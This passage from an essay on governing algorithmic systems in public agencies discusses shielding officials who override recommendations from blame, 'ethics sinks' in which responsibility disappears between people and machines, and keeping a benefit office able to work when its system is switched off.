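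Officials who are allowed to reject a system's recommendation also need protection from the consequences of doing so. A case handler who wrongly accepts a recommendation has followed normal procedure, but one who wrongly overrides it has made a personal mistake, and she will notice that difference even if her contract gives her full discretion. Green warns that agencies and software suppliers can use human oversight to shift blame for an algorithm's errors to junior staff. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, use the term "ethics sinks" for arrangements in which responsibility disappears between people and machines. They argue that these result from choices about the technology and the institution, so a government can avoid them. It could make a named senior official accountable for the system's error rate, and require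 as much explanation for accepting a doubtful recommendation as for rejecting it.

The stop button is useful only if the office can work without the system. An industrial robot may be in a "safe state" when it stands still, but a benefit system that stops leaves people without money for rent. Its safe state would be one in which existing payments continue and trained staff decide new claims, starting with the most urgent. The office could test whether it can manage this by switching the system off for a day each year and counting how many claims its staff can decide.
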